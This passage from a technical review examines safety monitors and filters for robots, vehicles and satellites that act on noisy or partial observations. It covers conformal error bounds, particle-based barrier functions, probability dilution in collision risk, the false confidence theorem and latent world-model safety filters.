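In tests, the error bounds held in 97.7% of cases for the racing car, with an average size of 0.092, and in 95.9% of cases for a pole balanced on a cart, with an average size of 0.041. The racing-car bounds were mostly below 0.03 for predictors that estimated safety directly from images, but reached 0.41 for predictors that first forecast a future image and then evaluated it. Even an error bound of 0.03 is too wide to check a risk limit of 0.01.

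The team also resampled its data so that half of the cases were unsafe. A predictor calibrated on such data gives the right probabilities when half of all cases are unsafe. If only one in 100 cases is unsafe on the real track, a predicted 90% chance of failure corresponds to a real chance of about 8%. The correction is easy with Bayes' rule, but the engineer has to know how often failures occur in actual use.

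In 2023, the direct predictors did better than the forecasting ones over long horizons. This surprised the team, which had expected the forecasting ones to do better because they learn how the scene changes. In 2025, Mao and colleagues found the opposite with newer forecasting networks. The ranking apparently depends on how good the forecaster is, so neither result shows which design is better in general.

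The 2025 work also adds experiments on small physical racing cars. When the images start to look different from the training data, the system retunes the network that classifies situations as safe or unsafe, making its outputs on the new images more confident without needing new labels. The work reports that this substantially reduced the share of unsafe situations classified as safe. However, retuning can also make the network more confident in a wrong answer, and an error bound calculated beforehand does not automatically apply afterwards.

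### Does it help to estimate the state first?

A monitor can base its warning directly on the readings, or it can first reconstruct the state and base the warning on that. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) compares the two approaches. The monitors take a short sequence of noisy readings and predict whether the system will enter the unsafe set within a fixed time. The dynamics are deterministic, so the true state determines whether this will happen, and all the uncertainty comes from the readings.

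The two-step version uses one network to reconstruct the recent states and another to classify them. A final round of training adjusts both networks together so that the second learns to account for the first one's errors. Both versions need a simulator to supply correct answers for training, and the two-step version also needs the true states.

The monitor outputs a set of answers, usually just "safe" or just "unsafe", but both if neither can be ruled out. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, here 95%, if new sequences are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration data. A separate rule rejects predictions that look unreliable.

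Cairoli and colleagues tested six simulated systems, with 50,000 training sequences and 10,000 test sequences for each. On an inverted pendulum that the monitor observed only through a noisy measure of its energy, the direct version was right 96.3% of the time and rejected 27% of its predictions, while the two-step version was right 98.4% of the time and rejected 10%. On a helicopter model with 28 variables, of which the monitor observed only the altitude, the direct version was right 99.6% of the time and the two-step version 99.8%.

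Those sequences were independent, unlike the readings from a running machine. When the team instead used overlapping sequences cut from longer runs, the direct version was more accurate on four of the six systems, including the pendulum, where its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 91.5% for the other version.

The overlap also voids the conformal guarantee, which requires that the order of the cases carry no information. The calibration data came from 850 runs, each cut into 100 sequences, and neighbouring sequences are nearly identical. The answer sets still contained the truth in 93.4% to 95.9% of cases. This is reassuring for these six systems, but the figures come from simulated runs and may not hold for other runs.

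In a further test on a water tank system, the team increased the measurement noise, and the monitors became less accurate and rejected more predictions. An engineer could use a rising rejection rate as an alarm, because she can measure it without knowing the true state. The average estimate in the lane example would not have worked as an alarm.

### Right on average, wrong when it matters

If 20 of 1,000 sequences lead to failure, a monitor that always outputs "safe" is right in 980 cases, so it meets a 95% guarantee but misses every failure. The monitors of Cairoli and colleagues are far better than this, but the 95% guarantee alone does not establish that they are.

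Counting the missed failures separately is more informative. On the independent pendulum data, the direct version labeled 155 dangerous sequences safe, and its rejection rule caught 148 of them, leaving seven undetected. The two-step version made only 91 such errors, but its rule caught 81, leaving ten. Although more accurate, the two-step version missed three more dangerous sequences, a difference that may be due to chance.

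Calibration has the same weakness. The lane sensor misses the edge 2% of the time by day and 18% at night, with half of the driving in each. A monitor that uses the combined rate of 10% gives a risk of 0.0055 after every first report of "centre". This is exactly right on average over all trips, but the true risk is 0.0011 by day and 0.0098 at night, so the monitor reports little more than half of the true risk at night.

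Adding the light level to the monitor's inputs would fix this error, but the inputs will still lack something else, such as rain or a dirty lens. The same image almost never occurs twice, so an engineer who has only data cannot count how often a given image leads to failure. She has to count failures over groups of images, and a group with a low overall failure rate can include a few images that often lead to failure.

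An engineer can also calibrate the monitor on failed runs alone, which bounds the share of failures that it misses. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 failures to guarantee that the monitor catches 95% of them, and 999 to guarantee 99.9%. If one run in 1,000 fails, collecting 999 failures takes about a million runs. A simulator can supply these runs, as long as it produces the same kinds of failure as the real machine.

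### Enlarging the obstacle

A robot can also allow for errors in its estimated position by keeping farther from obstacles. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses conformal prediction to set the extra distance. The method assumes known dynamics, bounded disturbances and an existing estimator, and it requires recorded runs in which the true state is available.

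Jahanshahi and Chen's example is a simulated robot that moves in a plane among round obstacles of radius 2. Its position readings are off by up to 0.1 in each direction, and it has no speed sensor. Like Geng and colleagues, Jahanshahi and Chen take the largest error from each recorded run. For a 95% guarantee with 500 runs, the bound is the 476th smallest of these errors, 0.0742. The robot therefore treats each obstacle as if its radius were about 2.07.

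A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, like the one for the taxiing aircraft, then finds the estimated states from which the robot can always avoid the enlarged obstacles. During operation, a *safety filter* changes each planned action as little as possible to keep the estimate among those states. Under the theorem, the true position stays clear of the real obstacles throughout the five-second horizon with probability at least 95%, provided that the robot starts in the certified set and the bounds on the disturbances and on how fast the error can grow are valid.

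Jahanshahi and Chen report that safety in simulation exceeded 95%, which they attribute to their worst-case assumptions, but they give no exact rate.

The 95% guarantee is an average over runs and does not apply to a particular state or trajectory. The filter reacts to each new estimate, but its safety margin is the same in fog as in clear air. If 4% of runs took place in fog and the estimator failed in all of them, the guarantee could still hold, and a robot in fog would have no protection.

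### Keeping the particles safe

A robot that tracks its belief can adjust the margin as that belief changes. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents the belief by *particles*, a large sample of states that the robot might be in. Between measurements, every particle moves according to the dynamics. When a measurement arrives, the program redraws the sample to include more of the states in which that measurement was likely.

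Their safety filter, a *belief barrier function*, changes the planned action as little as possible while keeping a required share of the particles out of the unsafe set until the next measurement. If the particles are independent draws from the correct belief, the true state behaves like one more draw. Conformal prediction then gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the true state stays safe over that interval. This guarantee is conditional on the measurements so far, unlike the one for enlarged obstacles, but it needs the correct observation model as well as the correct dynamics.

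Over $M$ measurements, the guarantee falls to $(1-\delta)^M$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and five measurements per second, it is about 0.61 after ten seconds. Guaranteeing 0.99 over the same ten seconds requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0002 per interval. That requires at least 4,975 particles, and with this minimum number the filter has to keep every particle safe.

The correct formula for this $\delta$ is $1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$, where $\delta_a$ is the permitted risk for the whole run. The paper's printed formula has $\delta_a$ in place of $1-\delta_a$, apparently a misprint. The printed version would give 0.088 here and lower the guaranteed probability of a safe run from 99% to 1%.

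The result for a whole run also assumes that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Suppose that the robot is in the unsafe set with probability 0.01, which is just acceptable for $\delta = 0.01$. A sensor that is wrong 1% of the time now reports that it is in the unsafe set. Bayes' rule raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = 0.5.$$

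The filter can no longer keep 99% of the particles safe, since half of them are already in the unsafe set. Vahs and colleagues mention this possibility and report that it never happened in their simulations or experiments. Assuming that it won't happen is still uncomfortable, because a robot most needs protection when a reading suddenly reveals danger. The filter's optimisation problem must also have a solution at every moment, and a finite set of particles only approximates independent draws from the true belief.

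In one simulated task, a robot must reach a goal using only noisy measurements of its distance from an antenna. The filter works alongside a simple steering rule and a learned component that moves the robot to places where it can locate itself better. The table shows the share of 100 runs that succeeded with each combination.

| Components | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
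| Steering rule | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Steering rule and safety filter | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Steering rule and information gathering | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With the filter but no information gathering, the robot mostly got stuck because it was too unsure of its position to pass the unsafe area.

In another task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to raise $\delta$ to 0.1 because the robot would not have moved at all with a stricter value. For a ten-second run with 50 measurements, the guaranteed probability of safety is then $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, but the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of simulated runs, depending on the settings. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative for this system over ten seconds, even though the filter appears to work well.

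The team also ran the system on a floating platform that imitates a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. The platform found its position by bumping into walls, using an 8,000-particle filter that ran 50 times a second. The calculation was fast enough for real hardware, but there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

### Acting on the estimate changes the data

All the learned predictors and error bounds rely on recorded runs. Once a machine starts to act on the estimate, its new runs may no longer resemble the recorded ones.

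Suppose the lane vehicle steers back whenever the monitor estimates the risk of the next step to be above 0.005, and otherwise follows its usual rule. After the first report of "centre", the estimate is 0.0055, so the vehicle steers back. If needless corrections are harmless, it no longer leaves the road. The new recordings contain many estimates of 0.0055 and no failures, so the monitor appears to overestimate the risk.

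If an engineer retrains the monitor on these recordings without including the vehicle's actions, the monitor will learn to assign no risk to a report of "centre". It will then stop intervening, and the vehicle will again leave the road in 38% of its 100-step runs. The original estimate correctly gave the risk of continuing with the usual rule, but the vehicle in these recordings had stopped following that rule.

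Choosing training data by the monitor's own uncertainty has a related effect. Cairoli and colleagues retrained their monitors on cases that the rejection rule had flagged and added some of these cases to the calibration data. The calibration data no longer matched the test data, which voids the guarantee. Even so, the share of the direct version's answer sets that contained the truth improved on the pendulum, from 95.3% to 96.6%.

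One remedy is to calibrate with the intervention switched off, in a simulator or on a closed track, and to treat the result only as the risk of not intervening. Another is to calibrate the complete system with the intervention switched on, as Jahanshahi and Chen do by recording their 500 runs with the safety filter active. Because the error bound determines the filter's behaviour, which can in turn change the errors, they prescribe repeating the calibration until the bound stabilizes.

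In the paper's example, the bound settles at once. The robot and its estimator receive the same control input, so the input cancels out of the estimation error and the filter does not affect that error. With a camera, the filter can affect the error. Steering a car away from a wall changes what the camera sees, and the perception network may make larger errors on the new views. The bound could then keep changing from one round to the next, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will settle.

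## How noisier data can make danger look less likely

A monitor or safety filter usually intervenes when its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. A worse sensor can make such a system less cautious when it should make it more cautious, because noise can push the estimate below the threshold and keep it there. The effect is best known from satellite tracking, where engineers call it *probability dilution*.

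### A direct hit with a tiny probability

When another object is about to pass close to a satellite, the operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe the standard way to calculate the probability of a collision. The other object crosses the plane perpendicular to the relative motion at a single point, and the two collide if this point lies within their combined radius $R$ of the satellite. Tracking data give an estimate of the crossing point, at a distance $D$ from the satellite. In the simplest case, the error in this estimate is normally distributed with the same standard deviation $S$ in both directions. The collision probability $P_c$ is then the share of a normal distribution, centred on the estimated point, that lies within $R$ of the satellite.

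If the best estimate is a direct hit, so that $D = 0$, the result is

$$P_c = 1 - e^{-R^2/2S^2}.$$

| Uncertainty | Best estimate is a direct hit | Best estimate is a miss by $5R$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S = R$ | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| $S = 3.5R$ | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| $S = 10R$ | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |
| $S = 100R$ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

When the estimate is a miss, more noise first raises the collision probability, because a collision becomes possible. Further noise lowers it, because the distribution spreads over an area that grows with $S^2$ while the collision circle stays the same size. At $S = 100R$, the probability is practically the same for both estimates. Such values are plausible, since satellites are metres across and Balch and colleagues put the usual uncertainty at hundreds of metres.

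NASA's conjunction assessment group reportedly treated encounters with a collision probability above $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ as high risk. Once $S$ exceeds about $34R$, the estimated probability cannot reach that level, even for a direct hit. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, this happens when $S$ exceeds about 170 metres.

Below the limit, the rule still misses some collisions. When $S$ is much larger than $R$,

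$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\, e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

If the objects really are heading for a head-on collision, $D$ comes entirely from tracking error, and the exponential factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability that $P_c$ exceeds a threshold $T$ is therefore $1 - 2TS^2/R^2$. With NASA's threshold, this gives 91.2% at $S = 10R$ and 64.8% at $S = 20R$, matching the figures Balch and colleagues report.

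Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, averaged this detection probability over the recorded encounters of three missions from 2021 to 2024. They used a threshold of $10^{-4}$ and the data available one day before closest approach. The averages were 0.71 for the Terra satellite, 0.70 for NOAA 20 and 0.39 for the Fermi space telescope, so the same threshold can give different satellites very different protection.

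### Two kinds of probability

An *aleatory* probability describes real randomness. It is the fraction of trials in which an event would occur if equivalent trials continued forever. An *epistemic* probability describes incomplete knowledge, possibly about something that is already settled. The probability that the lane vehicle drifts from centre to edge is aleatory. The 0.00005 in the table is epistemic, because a satellite either is or is not on a collision course.

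Balch and colleagues illustrate the difference with two satellites that are certain to collide unless a faulty thruster pushes one of them in a random direction. A more variable push makes the satellites more likely to miss each other, and therefore safer. Recalculating their paths from poorer radar data does not make them safer, because it does not move either satellite.

### The false confidence theorem

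Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general property of probabilities that represent knowledge. Their theorem has three premises:

- The belief in a proposition and the belief in its negation add up to 1.
- A probability density over a continuous unknown quantity $\theta$ represents the beliefs.
- For almost every possible data set, this density has a finite maximum.

Then for any true value of $\theta$, and any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

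$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\big[\text{Bel}(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge p.$$

Some false proposition is almost sure to receive a high degree of belief. To prove this, let $\eta$ be a number that the density's maximum stays below with probability at least $p$, and take a region of volume $\alpha/\eta$ around the true value. With probability at least $p$, the belief in this region is at most $\alpha$, so the false proposition that the value lies outside it receives belief of at least $1-\alpha$.

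In the satellite calculation, the density never exceeds $1/(2\pi S^2)$, so whatever the data, the calculation assigns a belief of at most 1% to a circle of radius $0.14S$ around the true crossing point. If that circle lies inside the collision circle and nearly fills it, the belief in "no collision" is always close to 99%, even though a collision will occur.

The proof is short, and critics find the result unsurprising. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of such sets is not a concern in itself, but it matters when one of them is important in practice.

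Martin (2024) partly answers the question in his title, *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* Roughly, the affected hypotheses are complements of convex sets (sets without dents or holes). "No collision" is one, because it covers everything outside a circle.

When the safe set is small, noise can instead make danger look more likely. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of a taxiway's centre line, and its estimated position is exactly on the line, with a standard deviation of 80 metres. With no other information, the calculated probability that it is off the taxiway is 92%. A controller that acted on this number would be too cautious.

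### Acting whenever a collision is plausible

Balch and colleagues propose replacing the collision probability with *confidence regions*, which are confidence intervals extended to positions in space. The operator draws one around each object's estimated position and moves the satellite if the regions overlap, after allowing for the objects' size. Noisier data enlarge the regions, which makes the rule more cautious.

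With regions that extend four standard deviations, the operator fails to act on at most 0.227% of real collision courses. This holds even if the two objects' tracking errors are related, provided the errors are normally distributed and unbiased.

NASA specialists Hejduk, Snow and Newman tested a similar overlap rule in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. Their rule used a single 95% region for the combined uncertainty. They examined about 11,000 encounters of twelve spacecraft from 2017 and 2018 and counted how many diluted cases would have required action under the rule.

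| Time before closest approach | $P_c$ above $10^{-4}$ | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 378 |

Nearly all of the additional manoeuvres would have been unnecessary. Each one uses fuel, interrupts the mission and carries some risk of its own, such as a thruster sticking.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept these numbers without seeing a paradox. If true crossing points are spread evenly over an area much larger than the uncertainty, about 50 of every million encounters in which $S$ is $100R$ and the best estimate is a direct hit will end in a collision. The calculated 0.00005 is then the true frequency as well as a degree of belief. Balch and colleagues concede in a footnote that one could call such a probability aleatory if the prior, the distribution assumed before the data arrive, is aleatory.

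The two sides calculate different frequencies. Balch and colleagues take the encounters that will end in a collision and calculate what fraction the operator detects, which is zero at $S = 100R$. The Bayesian takes the encounters with the same tracking data and calculates what fraction end in a collision. The two calculations therefore use different starting states for the reach probability. Without a manoeuvre, that probability is 1 from a collision course and averages 0.00005 over all the encounters that look the same to the operator.

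An operator who moved the satellite in all million cases would make 20,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a collision is compared with a manoeuvre. *Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) derives the threshold from this comparison. If a manoeuvre always prevents the collision, the operator should act when the collision probability exceeds the loss from a manoeuvre divided by the loss from a collision. A threshold of $10^{-4}$ implies that a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, so doing nothing at 0.00005 is correct. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad, because its debris endangers other satellites for decades, the threshold should be $10^{-5}$ and the operator should move in every case. The collision probability is the same either way, so any error is in the choice of threshold.

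The prior can also cause this problem. Elkantassi and Davison show that the standard formula follows from Bayes' rule only if every crossing point in an infinite plane is equally likely beforehand. Such a prior gives any finite circle no weight compared with the area outside it, which in effect places the other object infinitely far away.

Suppose instead that the other object is a spacecraft with an even chance of being aimed at the satellite, and that otherwise it crosses at random within $1{,}000R$. With $S = 100R$ and a best estimate of a direct hit, the collision probability is about 0.98 instead of 0.00005. At $S = 1{,}000R$ it falls to 0.56, and with still more noise it approaches 0.5. Adding noise always moves the estimated probability back toward the prior, which is reassuring only if the prior was both low and correct.

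Even some statisticians who use Bayesian methods distrust flat priors. Gelman (2015), in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities*, argues that these priors tend to produce overly strong conclusions, which real prior information often weakens. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, takes a non-Bayesian position but agrees that genuine prior information should be used when it exists.

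In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) attribute this problem to combining a vague prior with a nonlinear quantity such as distance. In their example, $R$ is 2, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The flat prior gives a collision probability just under 0.05. Their alternative, a *confidence distribution* for the distance itself, gives a confidence of 0.22 in a collision. This confidence is not an estimate of how often such encounters end in a collision. But if the true distance equals $R$, the method gives more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of data sets, regardless of the noise level.

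One remedy for a bad prior is to estimate a better one from past encounters. Morris and colleagues tried this for the Hubble telescope with a method from Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*. The fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. Even a good fit would be uncertain for close encounters, where it matters most, because nearly all recorded encounters are distant.

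They also compared the accumulated collision probabilities of two satellites with the predictions of a standard debris model. The totals were similar for NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2 the accumulated probability was much higher than the model's. A prior that favours distant encounters should have made it lower, so either the debris model or the accumulated probability must be wrong for that orbit.

### What operators do

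NASA still uses the collision probability to check compliance with conjunction assessment requirements (*Pc Calculation Approaches*, 2024). Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge that a low value caused by poor data does not show whether the satellite is safe, but they recommend treating it like any other low value because they think a satellite should be left alone unless there is evidence for moving it.

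They also point out that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, and that operators launch anyway. This is weaker than their argument from cost, because operators' willingness to accept a risk that nobody can remove does not show that a removable risk is not worth removing.

Some operators use a compromise called the *maximum probability*. When the data are poor, the software holds the estimate fixed and shrinks the uncertainty until the collision probability peaks. If the estimated distance $D$ is much larger than $R$, the peak is about $R^2/(eD^2)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Satcat, a tool for satellite operators, recommends acting if this value exceeds the usual threshold. In the NASA comparison, using the maximum probability roughly doubled the number of diluted cases that called for action. Hejduk and colleagues object that new tracking data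 usually move the estimate as well as shrinking the uncertainty, so the updated probability may exceed the calculated maximum.

The table shows the share of head-on collisions that each rule would detect in the simple case with equal uncertainty in both directions.

| Rule | $S = 10R$ | $S = 50R$ | $S = 100R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_c$ above $10^{-4}$ | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Maximum probability above $10^{-4}$ | 98% | 52% | 17% |
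| 95% region touches the collision circle | 96% | 95% | 95% |

### Controllers that wait for a high belief

The same thing can happen to any controller that acts only when its belief in danger passes a threshold. Suppose the lane vehicle steers back only when its belief that it is at the edge exceeds 0.3, and its sensor now makes errors at the centre as well as at the edge. The vehicle starts at the centre and holds course for one step.

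- If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time in both places, a report of "edge" raises the belief to 0.5, and the vehicle steers back.
- If it is wrong 30% of the time, the same report raises the belief only to 0.21. The vehicle holds course and waits for a second report. If it really was at the edge, it has by then left the road with probability 0.5.
- If the reports are coin flips, the belief creeps up towards 0.2 and never passes it. The vehicle never steers back.

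The belief is correct in all three cases because the model behind it is correct. With the useless sensor, a fifth of the vehicles still on the road are eventually at the edge, and holding course takes half of those off the road in the next step, a risk of 0.1. If a needless correction causes a departure only 2% of the time, steering back reduces that risk to 0.016. The threshold of 0.3 is therefore too high for these risks.

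Small obstacles are a more realistic danger. Suppose a robot's estimate of a pole's position has a standard deviation of one metre in each direction, and the combined radius of robot and pole is ten centimetres. Even when the robot is exactly at the pole's estimated position, the estimated probability of a collision is only 0.5%. A filter that permits a 1% risk at any one moment would let the robot drive straight through that spot, although the probability of hitting the pole over the whole pass is about 8%. An engineer can find such cases before deployment by calculating the highest estimated probability of danger that the sensor's readings can produce.

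### Three ways to respond

One response is to lower the threshold when the data are poor. To detect 95% of head-on collisions, the satellite operator would need a threshold of $0.05 \times R^2/2S^2$, which is $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ at $S = 10R$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ at $S = 100R$.

Another approach is to assume the worst case within a confidence region. For the satellite, this is almost the same rule. Under the adjusted threshold, the operator acts whenever $D$ is below $2.45S$, which is exactly when a 95% confidence region around the estimate contains the satellite. The two approaches differ more in harder problems. An adjusted threshold requires a new calculation of error rates for each combination of sensor noise and unsafe set. A confidence region is easier to reuse, but it may leave a robot among many obstacles with no permitted action, just as the worst-case sets of beliefs left the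 shields with none.

Both approaches fix the share of dangers the controller detects, regardless of how rare those dangers are. Morris and colleagues report that a rule designed to detect 99.99% of collisions would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as the present one. They also calculate that a much looser version, which tolerates missing 10% or more, could still detect at least as many collisions as the present rule. If the prior is reliable and the losses are known, a fixed threshold derived from those losses is better than either approach because it minimizes expected loss.

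In that comparison, the controller has to decide immediately. Balch and colleagues recommend collecting more data before deciding when a warning comes several days ahead. If new tracking reduced the uncertainty $S$ from $100R$ to $10R$ in the million encounters, the 95% overlap rule would require about 30,000 manoeuvres instead of a million and would still avoid about 48 of the 50 collisions.

The request for more data must not depend on the same threshold, or noise will suppress it too. According to Balch and colleagues, NASA's group monitored every encounter with a collision probability above $10^{-7}$. The calculated probability for a direct hit can reach that level until $S$ is about $2{,}200R$. A driverless car cannot wait a day for better measurements, but it can slow down, which gives its camera more time and shortens its braking distance. Slowing down is far less disruptive than an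 emergency stop, so a far lower probability of danger can trigger it.

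## States that the analysis leaves out

A reach probability counts only the failures that the model includes, so lowering the threshold does not guard against any others. In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the state consists only of the aircraft's position and heading. The aircraft cannot hit a baggage truck in this model, so the calculated probability of such a collision is zero, whatever the camera shows.

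### Errors that never occurred in the data

A confusion matrix also assigns zero probability to any error that did not occur in the test data. TaxiNet did not read a left-hand heading as a right-hand one in any of 2,101 images, so this error has probability zero in the Markov chain. Its true rate could still be as high as about 0.0014 at 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure. In the position table, TaxiNet read none of 629 images from the far right as left, which gives a higher bound of about 0.0048.

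The first zero makes little difference. Under the published rates, the aircraft makes a wrong left turn at its first decision with probability 0.12. If TaxiNet then reads the left-hand heading as right-hand, the controller may turn left again and exceed 35 degrees. An error rate of 0.0014 instead of zero would raise the probability of two wrong left turns from 0.000005 to at most about 0.00018. That adds less than 2% to the two-decision figure of 0.0098. The zero for the far right is more worrying, because a single wrong right turn from there takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

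Estimating a probability as zero does the most harm when all of the risk depends on that probability. Suppose an engineer photographs the edge of the road 100 times and the lane sensor never misses it. Her model then gives a reach probability of 0 at every horizon. But her images are also compatible with a miss rate of 0.03, and at that rate the vehicle would leave the road within 100 steps in about 13% of runs.

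The exact intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use avoid this mistake, because they give a zero count a positive upper limit. A simpler method is *Laplace smoothing*, which adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. It turns 0 out of 2,101 into 1 out of 2,104, or about 0.0005. This is a sensible estimate but not an upper bound, since the data are consistent with a probability almost three times as high. Neither method accounts for the baggage truck, because both need a list of possible outcomes and the truck is not on it.

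### Reachability inside a learned model

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write down the state at all. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, consider a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their *latent safety filter* learns the state from recorded camera images and actions, using three components:

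- An encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z$.
- A second network predicts the next latent state $z'$ from the present one and the robot's action $a$. Together with the encoder, it forms a *world model*.
- A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state counts as a failure.

The filter then looks for states from which failure is unavoidable, even if it is not yet visible. Once the robot has jerked the bag upwards, for example, the sweets may be sure to fall out whatever it does next. The value of a latent state is

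$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

This resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation for the taxiing aircraft, except that the robot picks the best action, where before an opponent picked the worst error. The usual controller runs while $V$ is positive, and the filter overrides it with the highest-value action when $V$ becomes negative. In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the team approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

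In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. The filter calculates a margin, $V$, rather than the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They point out that even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

### Dangers that the camera does not show

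*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when the latent state lacks the variable that determines safety. In the first experiment, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. A filter with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

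An ordinary image removes only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, while an infrared image removes 80%. Much of this difference doesn't show up in raw accuracy. A simple classifier labeled about 87% of the ordinary images correctly, but only because most of them show safe wax. Its accuracy was 63% when safe and overheated wax counted equally.

The camera-only world model also predicted the effects of the robot's actions incorrectly. In one recording where the robot lifted the pan in time, the model predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. A filter that relies on such predictions would rate lifting the pan as little safer than not lifting it.

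The remedy was to use the infrared camera only during training. The new world model received ordinary images, but it had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the ordinary images contained no more information about the temperature than before, so the filter had not learned when to lift the pan. It did so at widely varying temperatures, and on average earlier than the filter that had the infrared camera.

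In the second experiment, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. The camera shows a spill after it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only the camera estimated the probability of a spill at below 0.2 in more than half of the cases where the robot's next movements caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

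Here the team kept the world model unchanged and used conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills to choose a new threshold that would miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter then had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 0.02 or more, while the filter with touch could allow any movement below 0.24.

| Sensors | Full bottle: robot spilled | Empty bottle: filter allowed pouring |
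|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both filters came close to the target, but the one without touch usually stopped the robot from tilting an empty bottle, even though that is harmless. Calibration can compensate for a missing variable by making the robot more cautious. This worked here only because someone already knew about the danger and had recorded 50 examples of it.

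### Situations unlike the training data

A world model can also fail because its training data do not cover a situation. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car with two forbidden regions, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When they used the world model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter built on this model would classify the drive as safe.

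Their solution is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. Predictions from networks trained on the same data tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where there are none. The filter appends this disagreement to the latent state and treats a state as unsafe if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. It therefore avoids unfamiliar situations in the same way as known failures.

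The team tested this on a simulated robot that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three and must not drop the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that also avoids disagreement | 20% | 8% |

The new filter halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The threshold comes from conformal prediction on held-out runs, which limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. The dangerous error is mistaking an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, and calibrating for it would require recordings of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Seo and colleagues therefore do not guarantee a failure rate for the whole filter.

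This method would not solve the opaque bottle problem. The training data contained many full and many empty bottles, so the networks could all predict that either outcome was possible. The measure of disagreement excludes this uncertainty by design, because more data would not remove it.

### How much caution the representation forces

A world model's encoder sometimes discards a danger that the camera shows. It learns to keep whatever helps it predict the next latent state, and that may not include a small obstacle. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter has to block as a result.

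Each cell groups recorded transitions with similar latent states and similar actions. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe transitions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block the safe ones to block the unsafe ones. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in such mixed cells. To block every recorded unsafe transition, such a filter must also block at least that share of the safe ones. Filters in actual use can distinguish between transitions within a cell, so the overlap describes the latent state and is not a limit on every filter.

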